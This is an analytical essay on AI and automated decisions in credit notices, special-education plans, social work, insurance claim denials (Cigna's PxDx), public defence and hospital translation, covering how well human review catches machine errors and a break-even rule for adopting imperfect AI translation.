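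The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the example of a model that refuses an applicant because of her profession. The lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the reason, on the theory that profession predicts future earnings. The CFPB thought this would probably break the law. The applicant might spend a year earning more and be refused again, without ever learning that her profession counted against her. Similarly, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped could not just give "purchasing history" as the reason. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing credit lines for customers who used places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

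A year earlier, the bureau had said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) summarises. That is a strong rule, but lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to the risk of default. They could truthfully tell an applicant that her profession counted against her without telling her why.

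Neither document is in force. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day during a review of all its guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". Liput's July 2026 column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new CFPB circular from May 2026 on the same subject. The circular it describes matches the 2022 one so closely that Liput may have confused the two, so a lender should check with the bureau before relying on it.

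The duty still applies, because the circulars only interpreted the law. The 2023 circular's main point came from Regulation B, under which a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns refusal notices. One of them still makes the notices less useful, because since July 2026 the regulation has no longer recognised discrimination by effect. An applicant who learns that a lender marks down a mostly female profession therefore has a weaker basis for a federal complaint.

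From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The right to correct errors should help people whose files contain somebody else's debt. But a list of several hundred data points could be the kind of disclosure that Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect nobody to read.

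Lenders can cheaply check whether the reasons in their refusal notices are accurate, which applicants can't do themselves. They can take a sample of refused applications, improve the factor named in each notice and run the model again. If the score barely moves, the notice was probably wrong. A regulator could ask for the results.

### Plans for individual children

A lender writes a refusal notice after making its decision, but a special education team is supposed to work out what the individual child needs as it writes the plan.

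Teachers have quickly taken up AI for this work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, found in a 2025 survey that 57% of teachers licensed in special education had used AI in the previous school year to help with an individualized education program or a similar plan for a disabled pupil, up from 39% a year before. Fifteen percent had used it to write a plan in full. The survey covered about 800 teachers of grades 6 to 12, so the figures for special education come from a smaller group and are less certain.

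The figures measure use, not whether the plans got better or worse. "Help" could mean correcting the grammar of a paragraph the teacher had thought about for a week, or asking a chatbot for five reading goals for a ten-year-old with dyslexia. The chatbot's goals would probably be sensible, but they would be equally sensible for thousands of other children. A goal such as "read 90 words a minute correctly by June" is only worth writing if someone has measured that the child now reads 60 and has reason to think the child can reach 90.

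Many plans were generic before AI. Schools have long used banks of ready-made goals and copied text from one child's plan to another's, sometimes leaving the wrong name in. A teacher with 25 plans to write in a chronically underfunded school may write better ones with AI, especially if she spends the time she saves with the children. To compare plans written with and without AI, researchers could give experienced teachers a child's test results and several plans, without saying who wrote them, and ask which plan belongs to that child. If the teachers can't tell, the plan isn't individual, whether or not AI was used to write it.

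English councils must normally issue an education, health and care plan within 20 weeks of a request, but in 2024 they met that deadline for fewer than half of new plans. Some now use AI tools to draft the plan from reports by the child's school, psychologist, therapists and parents. Suppliers advertise large savings in drafting time, but drafting is only part of the delay. Councils are also short of educational psychologists, and a tool can't summarise a psychologist's report until the psychologist has seen the child and written it.

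Small changes of wording matter in these plans because a council must provide the special education that the plan specifies. If a therapist recommends one hour of speech therapy a week and the draft says "regular access to speech therapy", the draft reads well and seems faithful to the report, but the child has lost an enforceable right to the hour. Official guidance says that provision should be detailed, specific and normally quantified. Vague wording also saves the council money, so its staff have little incentive to look for it. Parents have at least 15 days to comment on a draft, and those who know the law, or can pay someone who does, are most likely to object.

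A council could also use the same software to protect the child, by having it list every recommendation in the professionals' reports and mark any that the draft omits or weakens. This would cost almost nothing, and parents could run the same check themselves. Human drafting is also a low standard to match. Families win at least part of their case in nearly all the appeals against councils that the special-needs tribunal decides, although families with strong cases are the most likely to appeal.

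### Records of what people told a social worker

Social workers in Britain increasingly record their conversations with families and use AI to transcribe and summarise them, sometimes under the headings of the council's assessment form. In 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published research on these tools based on interviews with social workers in 17 English and Scottish councils.

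Social workers generally reported that the tools saved time. Some also said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them because they no longer had to take notes. These benefits matter in a job where people often write up their visits in the evening. However, self-reports can miss the time a worker later spends correcting mistakes.

Some of the mistakes were serious. One AI summary indicated that a client had thoughts of suicide, though the client had never mentioned any. Social workers also said that some transcripts of conversations with children were nonsense. People are unlikely to act on a nonsensical transcript, but the next social worker, a doctor or a family court may rely on an invented remark about suicide. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but to find out how often, a council would need to compare a sample of summaries with the recordings.

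Interviewees differed widely in how carefully they checked the AI's output, and people who are short of time tend to trust a machine too much. Even accurate output carries a risk, because writing up a visit makes a social worker decide what mattered. While writing, they may realise that the mother's account of Tuesday doesn't fit what the child said. If a tool produces the assessment straight from the recording, they lose that chance to think. Staff could keep it by using AI for the transcript and writing the analysis themselves, which would still save much of the typing.

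### The Cigna case

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, whereas five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over the two months.

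The software Cigna used to refuse claims was simple, though press coverage often treats the case as a story about AI. It checked each claim against a list, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each condition. If the diagnosis didn't match, the system marked the claim for refusal. Former employees said doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and estimated that 50 claims took about ten seconds. Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade earlier.

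Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. The medical director who signed the refusal letter had turned down about 121,000 claims in two months. When van Terheyden appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although patients need a test to find out that they have one. An independent reviewer ruled for van Terheyden seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

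Cigna's internal documents show that in 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, reviewing each claim would have cost more than refusing it saved, which is why Cigna had paid many such claims before PxDx. The saving depended on skipping the review that the law required, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

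Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because the review came after the treatment. In a later statement, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it added that only a small subset of services went through PxDx. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, argued that it caught claims Cigna was entitled to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unnecessary tests. He may be right about many of those claims, since a list can be a good way to spot a test that makes no sense for a condition. But nobody outside Cigna knows what share of the 300,000 refusals were correct.

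In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica also reported, the chair of a congressional committee pointed out that about 80% of certain appealed refusals to approve treatment in advance were overturned. She suggested that PxDx might be making patients pay for care their insurance should cover. The comparison is weak because those refusals were a different kind of decision and people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

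Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that state law required it to examine each claim individually. Cigna moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuit was based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. The judge later rejected some of the plaintiffs' legal claims but let them amend their complaint, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026 both sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked for an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to seek to represent a wider class of patients, with arguments on that question running into March 2027. A similar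 case is under way in Connecticut.

A modern language model could do better than PxDx by reading the whole file, identifying the bone pain and the positive result, and recommending payment, at a far lower cost than a doctor. This would have given van Terheyden more individual consideration than he got from two Cigna doctors. But an insurer could also use the model to write a persuasive, personal-sounding letter for each of 300,000 refusals. Van Terheyden suspected that nobody had read his file because his letter was vague, and a well-written letter would have removed that clue.

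### Public defence

In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer for people accused of serious crimes who can't afford one. The ruling provided no money, and many states and counties have underfunded their public defenders since. Utah has assigned as many as 525 misdemeanour cases to a single defender, and some defenders in Louisiana have had 1,000 clients, which allows two hours per client in a 2,000-hour working year. A court held New Mexico's chief defender in contempt after his overloaded office failed to appear in five cases.

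Courts rarely correct a defense lawyer's poor work. To overturn a conviction on this ground, a defendant must generally show both that the lawyer's performance was unreasonably bad and that competent work would probably have changed the outcome. That is hard to prove when the complaint is that the lawyer missed a useful minute in a long recording.

Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former defenders and one investigator for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). They conducted the last interview in March 2026 for an updated version of the study. Ten of the 17 had never used AI for work. Six were law professors, and many working defenders were too busy to take part or not allowed to accept payment for it, so the sample may underrepresent the offices under most strain.

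Sixteen of the 17 interviewees wanted AI for reviewing evidence. Police body cameras and recorded jail calls now produce more material than a defender can get through. One interviewee described prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, of which perhaps 10 had nothing to do with the crime. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Defenders wanted searchable transcripts, summaries, and the exact time an officer read a suspect his rights. Three said their offices already used such tools. They would search the transcript for a word, then play that part of the recording to check that the software had transcribed it correctly.

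That check catches a wrong word in the transcript, but not a missing one. If speech recognition garbles the sentence in which a witness contradicts herself, a search won't find it. Cheong and colleagues raise a related worry about jail calls in African American English, a dialect that language models have treated less favourably in tests. Even so, a flawed transcript of 12 hours of video clearly helps a defender who would otherwise have watched none of it.

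The interviewees were less impressed with AI legal research. Nine described AI output as unhelpful or unreliable. One asked a legal research tool about temporary insanity in Missouri and received a plausible answer citing a case that did not support it. Looking up a citation is an easy way to catch an invented case, but catching an invented holding requires reading the case. Lawyers don't always even look up the citation. By April 2026, one tracker had counted 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations identified by courts, 509 involving lawyers and 803 involving people who represented themselves.

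Lack of money and concerns about confidentiality also limited the defenders' use of AI. One private lawyer who takes public cases could not afford a standard legal database, let alone an AI service. Several defenders refused to put client information into any system their office had not approved. Some prosecutors release sensitive evidence only if the defence agrees not to submit it to AI, even for transcription. The prosecution, which is better funded, can therefore limit how the defence saves time.

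Almost all of the defenders were happy to have AI rewrite a letter at a sixth-grade reading level, but not to let it replace the conversation in which a frightened person decides whether to plead guilty. "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines," one said. Another explained what such conversations can uncover. One client had grown up watching his father beat his mother, which nobody would have learned from the police video. A judge who knows that can impose three to five years instead of five to ten.

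Whether AI helps clients depends on how the hours it saves are used. A defender who saves two hours reviewing a recording could spend them with the client at the jail. But if the county sees that defenders are getting through evidence faster, it could assign each of them more cases, and the client would get no more time than before.

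## Does human review catch the errors?

Cigna's doctors reviewed claims only by signing them. Human review of machine translation could have the same problem, because a regulator can easily confirm that someone approved a translated discharge sheet, but not that they compared it with the English original.

### What the review clause requires

The federal health care rule in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three cases: the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English proficiency, accuracy is essential, or the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

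The clause was in force in the version of the rules dated July 20, 2026, and appears not to have changed since. In June, HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, which include the language rules.

Instructions for a feeding tube clearly need review and an appointment reminder probably doesn't, but bills, portal messages and leaflets fall in between. The regulations don't define "critical", and Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer interviewed by Haynes, said this leaves the decision to each health system. Haynes lists post-discharge notes among the low-risk uses that Californian organisations tried first, although a note about medicines would seem to need accuracy. One vendor, Opalite Health, sorts material into low, medium and high risk and flags only medium- and high-risk material for human review. A hospital that accepts those settings largely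 lets the vendor decide what the clause covers.

The rules don't define "review" either. eCFR's *Definitions* sets out a translator's qualifications but not what the translator must do with a machine's draft. HHS's earlier wording, quoted by the translation news site Slator, was clearer. It let a provider rely on automatic translation only after a qualified translator had checked its accuracy and made any necessary corrections. A hospital could argue that the current clause allows a quick read of the Somali translation alone, but this would be hard to reconcile with the separate requirement that language help be accurate.

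The clause makes no exception for review after delivery. HHS allowed one in its explanation of the rule, published on GovInfo, and repeated it in a December 2024 letter, which is guidance and does not bind the public. The exception covers urgent situations in which a translator can't check the text in time, such as when an ambulance crew is treating someone and no other language help is available. A qualified translator must still check the translation "as soon as practicable". A hospital that sends families home every afternoon would have trouble calling that an emergency, because it can arrange reviewers in advance. But HHS may consider the place and the hour when it judges whether a provider took reasonable steps, so a small rural hospital at midnight on a Saturday has a stronger case than a large city hospital at noon.

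HHS did not explain what a hospital should do if the later check finds a mistake. If a parent is already giving the wrong dose, the check helps only if someone contacts her. HHS wrote in the letter that patients should be warned of possible errors when the clause doesn't require review. A warning may make a parent more cautious, but it doesn't show her which sentence is wrong.

### From two hours to ten minutes

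About 70% of patients at Children's Hospital Los Angeles speak Spanish. Before the hospital adopted AI, its interpreters spent up to two hours per discharge translating summaries and educational material, which limited them to roughly four discharges a day. Now an interpreter pastes the English into a secure website run by the start-up Jaide Health and corrects the Spanish draft before the family gets it. Haynes says that this takes 5 to 10 minutes and that all the hospital's interpreters use the system for written discharge instructions.

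That greatly helps families who would otherwise have waited or gone home without a translation, and it gives interpreters more time for complicated cases. But the rules define interpreters and translators separately, so a hospital that uses interpreters as reviewers needs to confirm that they can write both languages well.

The evidence on quality comes from Jaide's own evaluation, in which more than 99% of Spanish discharge summaries were "medically acceptable" based on the interpreters' feedback. Under Jaide's method, reviewers classify their edits as style, clarity or critical errors of meaning, and most of the edits in Los Angeles concerned style. The 99% figure is plausible, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 did about as well in Spanish in the Boston study. But it can't show how many errors the interpreters missed, because a summary with a missing dose still counts as acceptable if the interpreter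 overlooks the omission.

The pace of review gives some reason for concern. A reviewer who spends 5 to 10 minutes on a 243-word sheet, the median length in Seattle, covers about 1,460 to 2,920 words an hour. ISO 17100, the main international standard for translation services, requires a second person to revise each translation against the original, and a common rule of thumb for this work is about 1,000 words an hour. At that rate the sheet would take about 15 minutes, and Minnesota's linguists seem to have a little over 20 minutes.

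The Los Angeles documents may also be longer than Seattle's. Translators working from scratch typically produce 250 to 300 words an hour, so a two-hour job was probably 500 to 600 words long. Checking that many words in 5 to 10 minutes would mean reviewing 3,000 to 7,200 words an hour. But two hours was the maximum, and the shorter times may come from easier documents.

Reading a 243-word sheet once in each language takes about two minutes, which leaves a fast reviewer three to eight minutes to compare and correct. That may well be enough for a routine Spanish sheet with few mistakes, but it would be far too little for a Somali sheet in which most sections need rewriting. A hospital therefore shouldn't set the same time allowance for every language.

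### Do reviewers notice fluent errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Biel (2026) warns in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* that fluent AI text creates an "illusion of quality" that may encourage this bias. In a 2025 survey that Biel cites, half the translators found text from generative AI easier to revise than text from dedicated translation software. This could mean that the generative AI drafts are better, or that their errors are harder to see.

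An experiment with student translators in Japan suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (Masaru Yamada, 2019) compared students' corrections of drafts from Google's newer system with earlier results from older, clumsier software. The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the newer drafts, apparently because those errors resembled ones a person would make. Professionals should do better than students, but they face the same kind of error.

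Better drafts can produce better final translations even when reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose an old tool makes 10 serious errors in 100 sheets and the reviewer catches 80% of them, which leaves two. If a new tool makes three and the reviewer catches half, an average of 1.5 remain. Families are slightly safer because the software improved, but the hospital would be wrong to assume that its reviewer still catches 80%.

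Medicine has stronger evidence of automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced often went along with wrong suggestions, and their accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Translators may resist bad suggestions better, because a sentence with the English beside it is easier to judge than a mammogram.

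Time pressure seems to make human review less reliable. Kate Goddard and colleagues' review *Automation Bias* (2012) found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, and listed workload and time constraints among the factors that increase reliance on such advice. There is less direct evidence on translators correcting drafts under time pressure, but Biel describes clients who ask translators to correct machine drafts because it is quicker and cheaper, yet expect the quality of human translation.

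Reviewers may also become less alert as errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a translation is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good Spanish sheets in a row has similar reasons to relax. Her manager, seeing few corrections, also has a reason to give her less time.

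Other studies show that review can work. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli and colleagues, 2019) tested professional translators on financial texts. Those who corrected machine drafts saved considerable time and produced work of equal or slightly better quality. In the medical study by Brewster and colleagues, linguists' corrections brought GPT-4o's drafts at least roughly level with professional translations, even in Armenian and Somali. Neither study tested what happens when an institution then cuts the time allowed for review.

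### Can a review requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that when governments want to use an algorithm for important decisions, they often respond to worries about mistakes by requiring a person to oversee it. But research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and sometimes override good advice. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable without correcting it. When something goes wrong, the person overseeing the algorithm may also be blamed for a choice that senior officials made.

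The Section 1557 clause fits the first part of this argument quite well, because the prospect of human review helped justify allowing a tool that HHS considered unreliable. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a qualified translator to check every machine translation, while insurers and other providers said the technology could reduce costs. HHS acknowledged that machine translation "still carries significant potential for error" but thought the clause struck "an appropriate balance". In its explanation, HHS cited no evidence of how many errors reviewers catch.

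The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This evidence is more persuasive than most laboratory studies because the staff were handling real cases.

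The hotline staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. A translation reviewer has an even better check, the English text. A translator who compares the two versions can see immediately that "twice a day" has become "three times a day". Many of the algorithms that worry Green predict events, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and nobody can check such a prediction when making the decision. Green's argument is therefore weaker for translation than for prediction, provided that the reviewer makes the comparison.

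Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to let the public examine its case before going ahead. He doesn't propose removing people from the process. A hospital could meet the first two conditions fairly cheaply by testing the tool and its reviewers in each language, but the present clause requires neither test.

### Languages without reviewers

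Machine translation tends to be worst in the languages with the fewest qualified people to correct it. A shortage of professional translators leaves models with fewer translated texts to learn from and hospitals with fewer people to check the output.

Contra Costa Health, a public system near San Francisco, employs 11 full-time interpreters and must support more than a dozen languages, including Khmu, spoken mainly in Laos. Staff told Haynes that patients have arrived in the emergency and maternity departments speaking languages that neither the interpreters nor the backup telephone service could cover. County policy requires a person to check all direct communication with patients, but doctors have limited discretion to bypass this check in an emergency, for example to share treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. The exception is therefore most likely to apply to patients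 whose language the software handles worst.

Uneven demand makes the shortage harder to fix. A health plan in San Joaquin told Haynes that a few members with high needs can cause demand for a less common language to surge and then drop. A single institution cannot easily keep a qualified reviewer on staff for such work.

Reviewers in these languages also have more to correct. In Seattle, the Spanish sections already matched the professional translations. Judging by the error rates there, a reviewer would have to fix about 62% of the faulty Chinese sections and 86% of the faulty Somali ones to do the same, without adding any new errors. When a draft has that many errors, translating the sheet from scratch may be quicker.

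Hospitals could share reviewers and use software to decide which drafts the reviewers see first. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Nikita Mehandru and colleagues tested two aids for doctors judging machine-translated discharge instructions. An automatic quality estimate helped the doctors decide when to rely on a translation, while translating the text back into English helped them find harmful errors that the estimate missed. These aids could keep some bad translations from reaching families, but they don't satisfy the clause, because a doctor who can't read the translation is not a qualified translator.

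### Testing the reviewers

A reviewer needs the English and the translation side by side, because she can't tell that a sentence is missing by reading the translation alone. She also needs enough time, which depends on the language and the text. A hospital can estimate that time by timing careful reviews before it sets a target. If it pays by the page, a reviewer who stops to check a dosage earns less per hour.

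The reviewer must also be able to reject a draft. One clinician in a Californian network of health centres summed up the position there as "If you sign it, it's your responsibility". Holding the reviewer responsible is reasonable only if she can realistically refuse to sign. If the family is waiting and the hospital has no other way to help them, she will be under pressure to approve a page she doubts. A telephone interpreter who can go through the instructions that afternoon makes refusing much easier.

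Hospitals can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, much as airports project images of weapons onto baggage scans to test screeners. A translator could delete a warning from a good Spanish draft or change "fifteen" to "fifty", and the system would keep that sheet from reaching any family. The planted errors must be fluent, because a reviewer who catches gibberish may still miss a plausible wrong dose.

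Suppose a hospital plants 50 serious errors during a year and its reviewers catch 45, or 90%. If they also corrected 90 real serious errors, there were probably about 100 in all, and about 10 reached families. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 78% to 97%, so reviewers could have missed as few as three real errors or as many as 25. The hospital would still learn far more from this estimate than from a log of signatures.

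The calculation depends on a record of corrections that separates serious errors from changes of style, as Jaide's system does. The record can also show which templates, drug names and languages need the most corrections, so that the hospital can fix a template or stop using the tool for a language. Without planted errors, a month with no serious corrections could mean either that the drafts were good or that the reviewer stopped looking. For a hospital that issues 10,000 translated sheets a year, planting 50 errors would mean altering one sheet in 200.

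## When is an imperfect AI service better than what people would otherwise get?

Many hospitals have neither the qualified staff nor the time to review AI translations. Most people who are entitled to language help don't get a professional translator. They get a sheet in English, a relative who interprets, or a translation that arrives days after they have gone home. The strongest case for cheap AI compares it with these alternatives, while critics of machine translation usually compare it with a professional translator. A tool available at any hour in forty languages could help far more people than a better service that is seldom available.

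### What people got without AI

Coverage is the share of people entitled to a service who receive it in any form. The best estimate for interpreting in emergency departments comes from *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries. Staff used a professional interpreter in 29% of the visits that needed one. The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults. It was 33% in the United States, 14% elsewhere, and 0.3% in one Canadian department.

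These figures exclude patients who declined an interpreter or whose doctor spoke their language, so people who didn't want help don't explain why the figures are low. The figures vary greatly between hospitals, and only five of the 32 studies in the full review date from the 2020s. Still, the review found no significant change between 1997 and 2025, even though telephone and video interpreting became much easier to arrange. Anyone who opposes AI because human interpreters are better has to explain why more patients would get one in the future.

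Coverage of written instructions looks worse. In *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 100 patients who preferred a language other than English and left a New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. Eight had received instructions in their preferred language: four of the 20 who spoke Spanish, two of the 20 who spoke Haitian Creole, one of the 20 who spoke Cape Verdean Creole, one of the 20 who spoke Vietnamese, and none of the 20 in a mixed group that included Somali speakers. Wu and colleagues quote the 8% figure, but the sample had 20 patients from each language group, so the figure would understate the hospital's overall coverage if most of its patients who preferred another language spoke Spanish.

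Two New York emergency departments did much better. In *Unveiling the gaps*, Jiang, Sats and colleagues (2025) had observers follow patients there from September 2023 to March 2024. About half of those who preferred a language other than English left with papers in that language. Both departments had interpreters available around the clock, but staff sometimes had to hunt for the tablet used to call them. Only 61% of these patients received written advice on when to come back, compared with 91% of English speakers, and a translation tool can't add advice that staff left out.

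*Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 230 American primary care doctors, conducted between October 2024 and April 2025. Half regularly used professional interpreters, and 53% regularly used relatives or untrained staff. Only 28% of doctors in private practice regularly used professionals, compared with 68% in large medical groups, which suggests that money and organisation matter a good deal. Across Oregon's Medicaid programme, the share of visits with an interpreter who met the state's standards rose from 5.6% in 2022 to 10.7% in 2023, according to Lerten, writing for the local news site KTVZ. The state's long-term benchmark for 2024 was 75%, and Oregon Health Authority's *2026 Health Equity Meaningful Access* (2025) shows that the benchmark fell to 50% for 2025.

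Relatives help, but not reliably. In the Massachusetts recordings by Glenn Flores and colleagues, 22% of the errors made by untrained interpreters could have affected the child's care. The share was about the same when nobody interpreted (20%) and much lower for professionals (12%). An AI interpreter only slightly better than a relative would therefore improve on what many families have now. It would also spare children from telling a parent about a diagnosis.

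### A break-even rule

Suppose a hospital plans to move every patient who needs a translated sheet to AI. Let *u* be the chance of a harmful failure when a family gets no translation, *a* the chance with AI, and *m* the chance with a human translator. Let *h* be the share of families who already had a human translation. Before the change, the average chance of failure is

*hm* + (1 − *h*)*u*

and afterwards it is *a*. The change reduces failures only if *a* is smaller than the first expression. Rearranged, that means

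*h* < (*u* − *a*) / (*u* − *m*)

The fraction is what a family with no translation help gains from AI, divided by what it would gain from a human translator. If AI provides 80% of the benefit of a human translator, moving everyone to AI helps overall as long as fewer than 80% of families had a human translator to begin with.

The whole-sheet results from Martos and colleagues give *a* and *m* if a sheet with at least one clinically impactful error counts as a failure. Setting *u* = 1 treats an English sheet as useless to a family that can't read it. In Spanish, *a* = 0.235 and *m* = 0.118, so the threshold is 0.765 / 0.882, or about 87%. In Somali, *a* = 0.971 and *m* = 0.324, so the threshold is about 4%. A hospital that already translated one Somali sheet in 20 would do more harm than good by switching everyone to that software.

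An English sheet can still be useful, though. A neighbour may read it aloud, or an interpreter may already have explained the main points. The table shows how the threshold falls as *u* falls. "Never" means that AI fails more often than the English sheet, so switching to AI does harm even if nobody had a human translation before.

| Language | *u* = 1 | *u* = 0.9 | *u* = 0.8 | *u* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
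| Spanish | 87% | 85% | 83% | 69% |
| Vietnamese | 29% | 15% | Never | Never |
| Chinese | 29% | 6% | Never | Never |
| Somali | 4% | Never | Never | Never |

The Spanish result holds even if English sheets fail only half the time. The threshold is then 69%, well above the 20% coverage that Austad and colleagues found for Spanish speakers and above the roughly half covered in New York. The Somali result is equally clear in the opposite direction, at least for the software tested in Seattle. For Vietnamese and Chinese, the result depends on how often English sheets fail, which hospitals rarely measure.

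### How low could *u* be?

*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) reports a London experiment with 91 healthy volunteers who preferred Bengali or Sylheti. Each had a simulated appointment about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer, with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Half received the usual consent form in English and half received a bilingual one. Afterwards, 35% of those with the English form understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 60% of those with the bilingual form.

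On that one point, *u* was about 0.65 with an interpreter in the room, and *m* was about 0.40. Spoken help apparently makes up for an English document for some people, but a written translation still adds a lot. A hospital that provides an interpreter can't assume that the written document doesn't matter.

Families can also translate the English sheet themselves by photographing it with a phone. If half of Spanish-speaking families do this with a tool as good as the hospital's, and the English sheet is no use to the rest, *u* drops to about 0.62 and the Spanish threshold to 76%. If every family did it, the hospital's software would add nothing, and replacing even one human translator would be a loss. The hospital could still help by offering a tool it had tested, since families choosing an app on the spot can't test it themselves.

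### What the rule leaves out

The calculation gives every faulty sheet the same weight, whether it has one error that might delay care or six that might injure the child. This counts heavily against AI in languages where errors are common but scattered. Counting 30- to 80-word sections instead of whole sheets, and keeping *u* at 1, raises the threshold to 69% for Vietnamese, 60% for Chinese and 9% for Somali. In Spanish it reaches 100%, because AI and the professionals had the same number of faulty sections. The right count depends on how families use a sheet. Counting sections suits someone who looks up only the fever advice, but someone giving five medicines needs the instructions for all of them to be correct.

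The rule also assumes that a wrong instruction is no worse than an unreadable one, but it often is. A parent who can't read the sheet knows it and may call the hospital, whereas a parent who reads a fluent but wrong dose will probably give it. If a wrong instruction does *w* times as much harm as an unreadable one, the threshold becomes (*u* − *wa*) / (*u* − *wm*). With *u* = 1, doubling the harm lowers the Spanish threshold from 87% to 69%, and quadrupling it lowers the threshold to 11%. In Somali, a wrong instruction has to be only about 3% worse than an unreadable one for AI never to be the better choice. I think this is the most important assumption for a hospital to check, so a careful hospital would ask its own clinicians to estimate *w* before buying anything.

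Errors can also matter less than a grader expects. Hibbs and colleagues gave 121 volunteers a booklet about myeloma, translated into Bengali by either a professional or Google Translate. Independent assessors found 11 critical errors in the machine version and one in the professional version. For example, Google Translate turned a sentence saying that the medicine would help kill myeloma cells into an instruction to the patient to kill as many as possible. Yet 16% of those who read the machine version understood the aim of treatment, compared with 15% of those who read the professional version. The study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference either way. More worryingly, about five in six readers of each version did not understand the aim of treatment.

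The Spanish threshold is also based on a difference that was not statistically significant. If AI and the professionals are equally good, the threshold is 100% and replacing human translation leaves patients no worse off. Newer models may have passed that point in Spanish, given how well Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated the free-text instructions that Carreras Tartak and colleagues tested.

For other languages, a hospital can use the same rule to work out how good a new model has to be. Suppose English sheets fail Somali-speaking families 80% of the time and 8% of families already get a human translation. AI then helps on average if fewer than 76% of its sheets contain a serious error. If half the families already get a human translation, the figure has to be below 56%. Both targets are much easier than matching a professional translator, and a current model may well meet them, but the hospital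 would have to test it in Somali to find out.

### Does AI add to human help or replace it?

The threshold matters only if the hospital moves everyone to AI. If it keeps its translators and uses AI for families who would otherwise get only English, the change helps whenever *a* is less than *u*, whatever *h* is.

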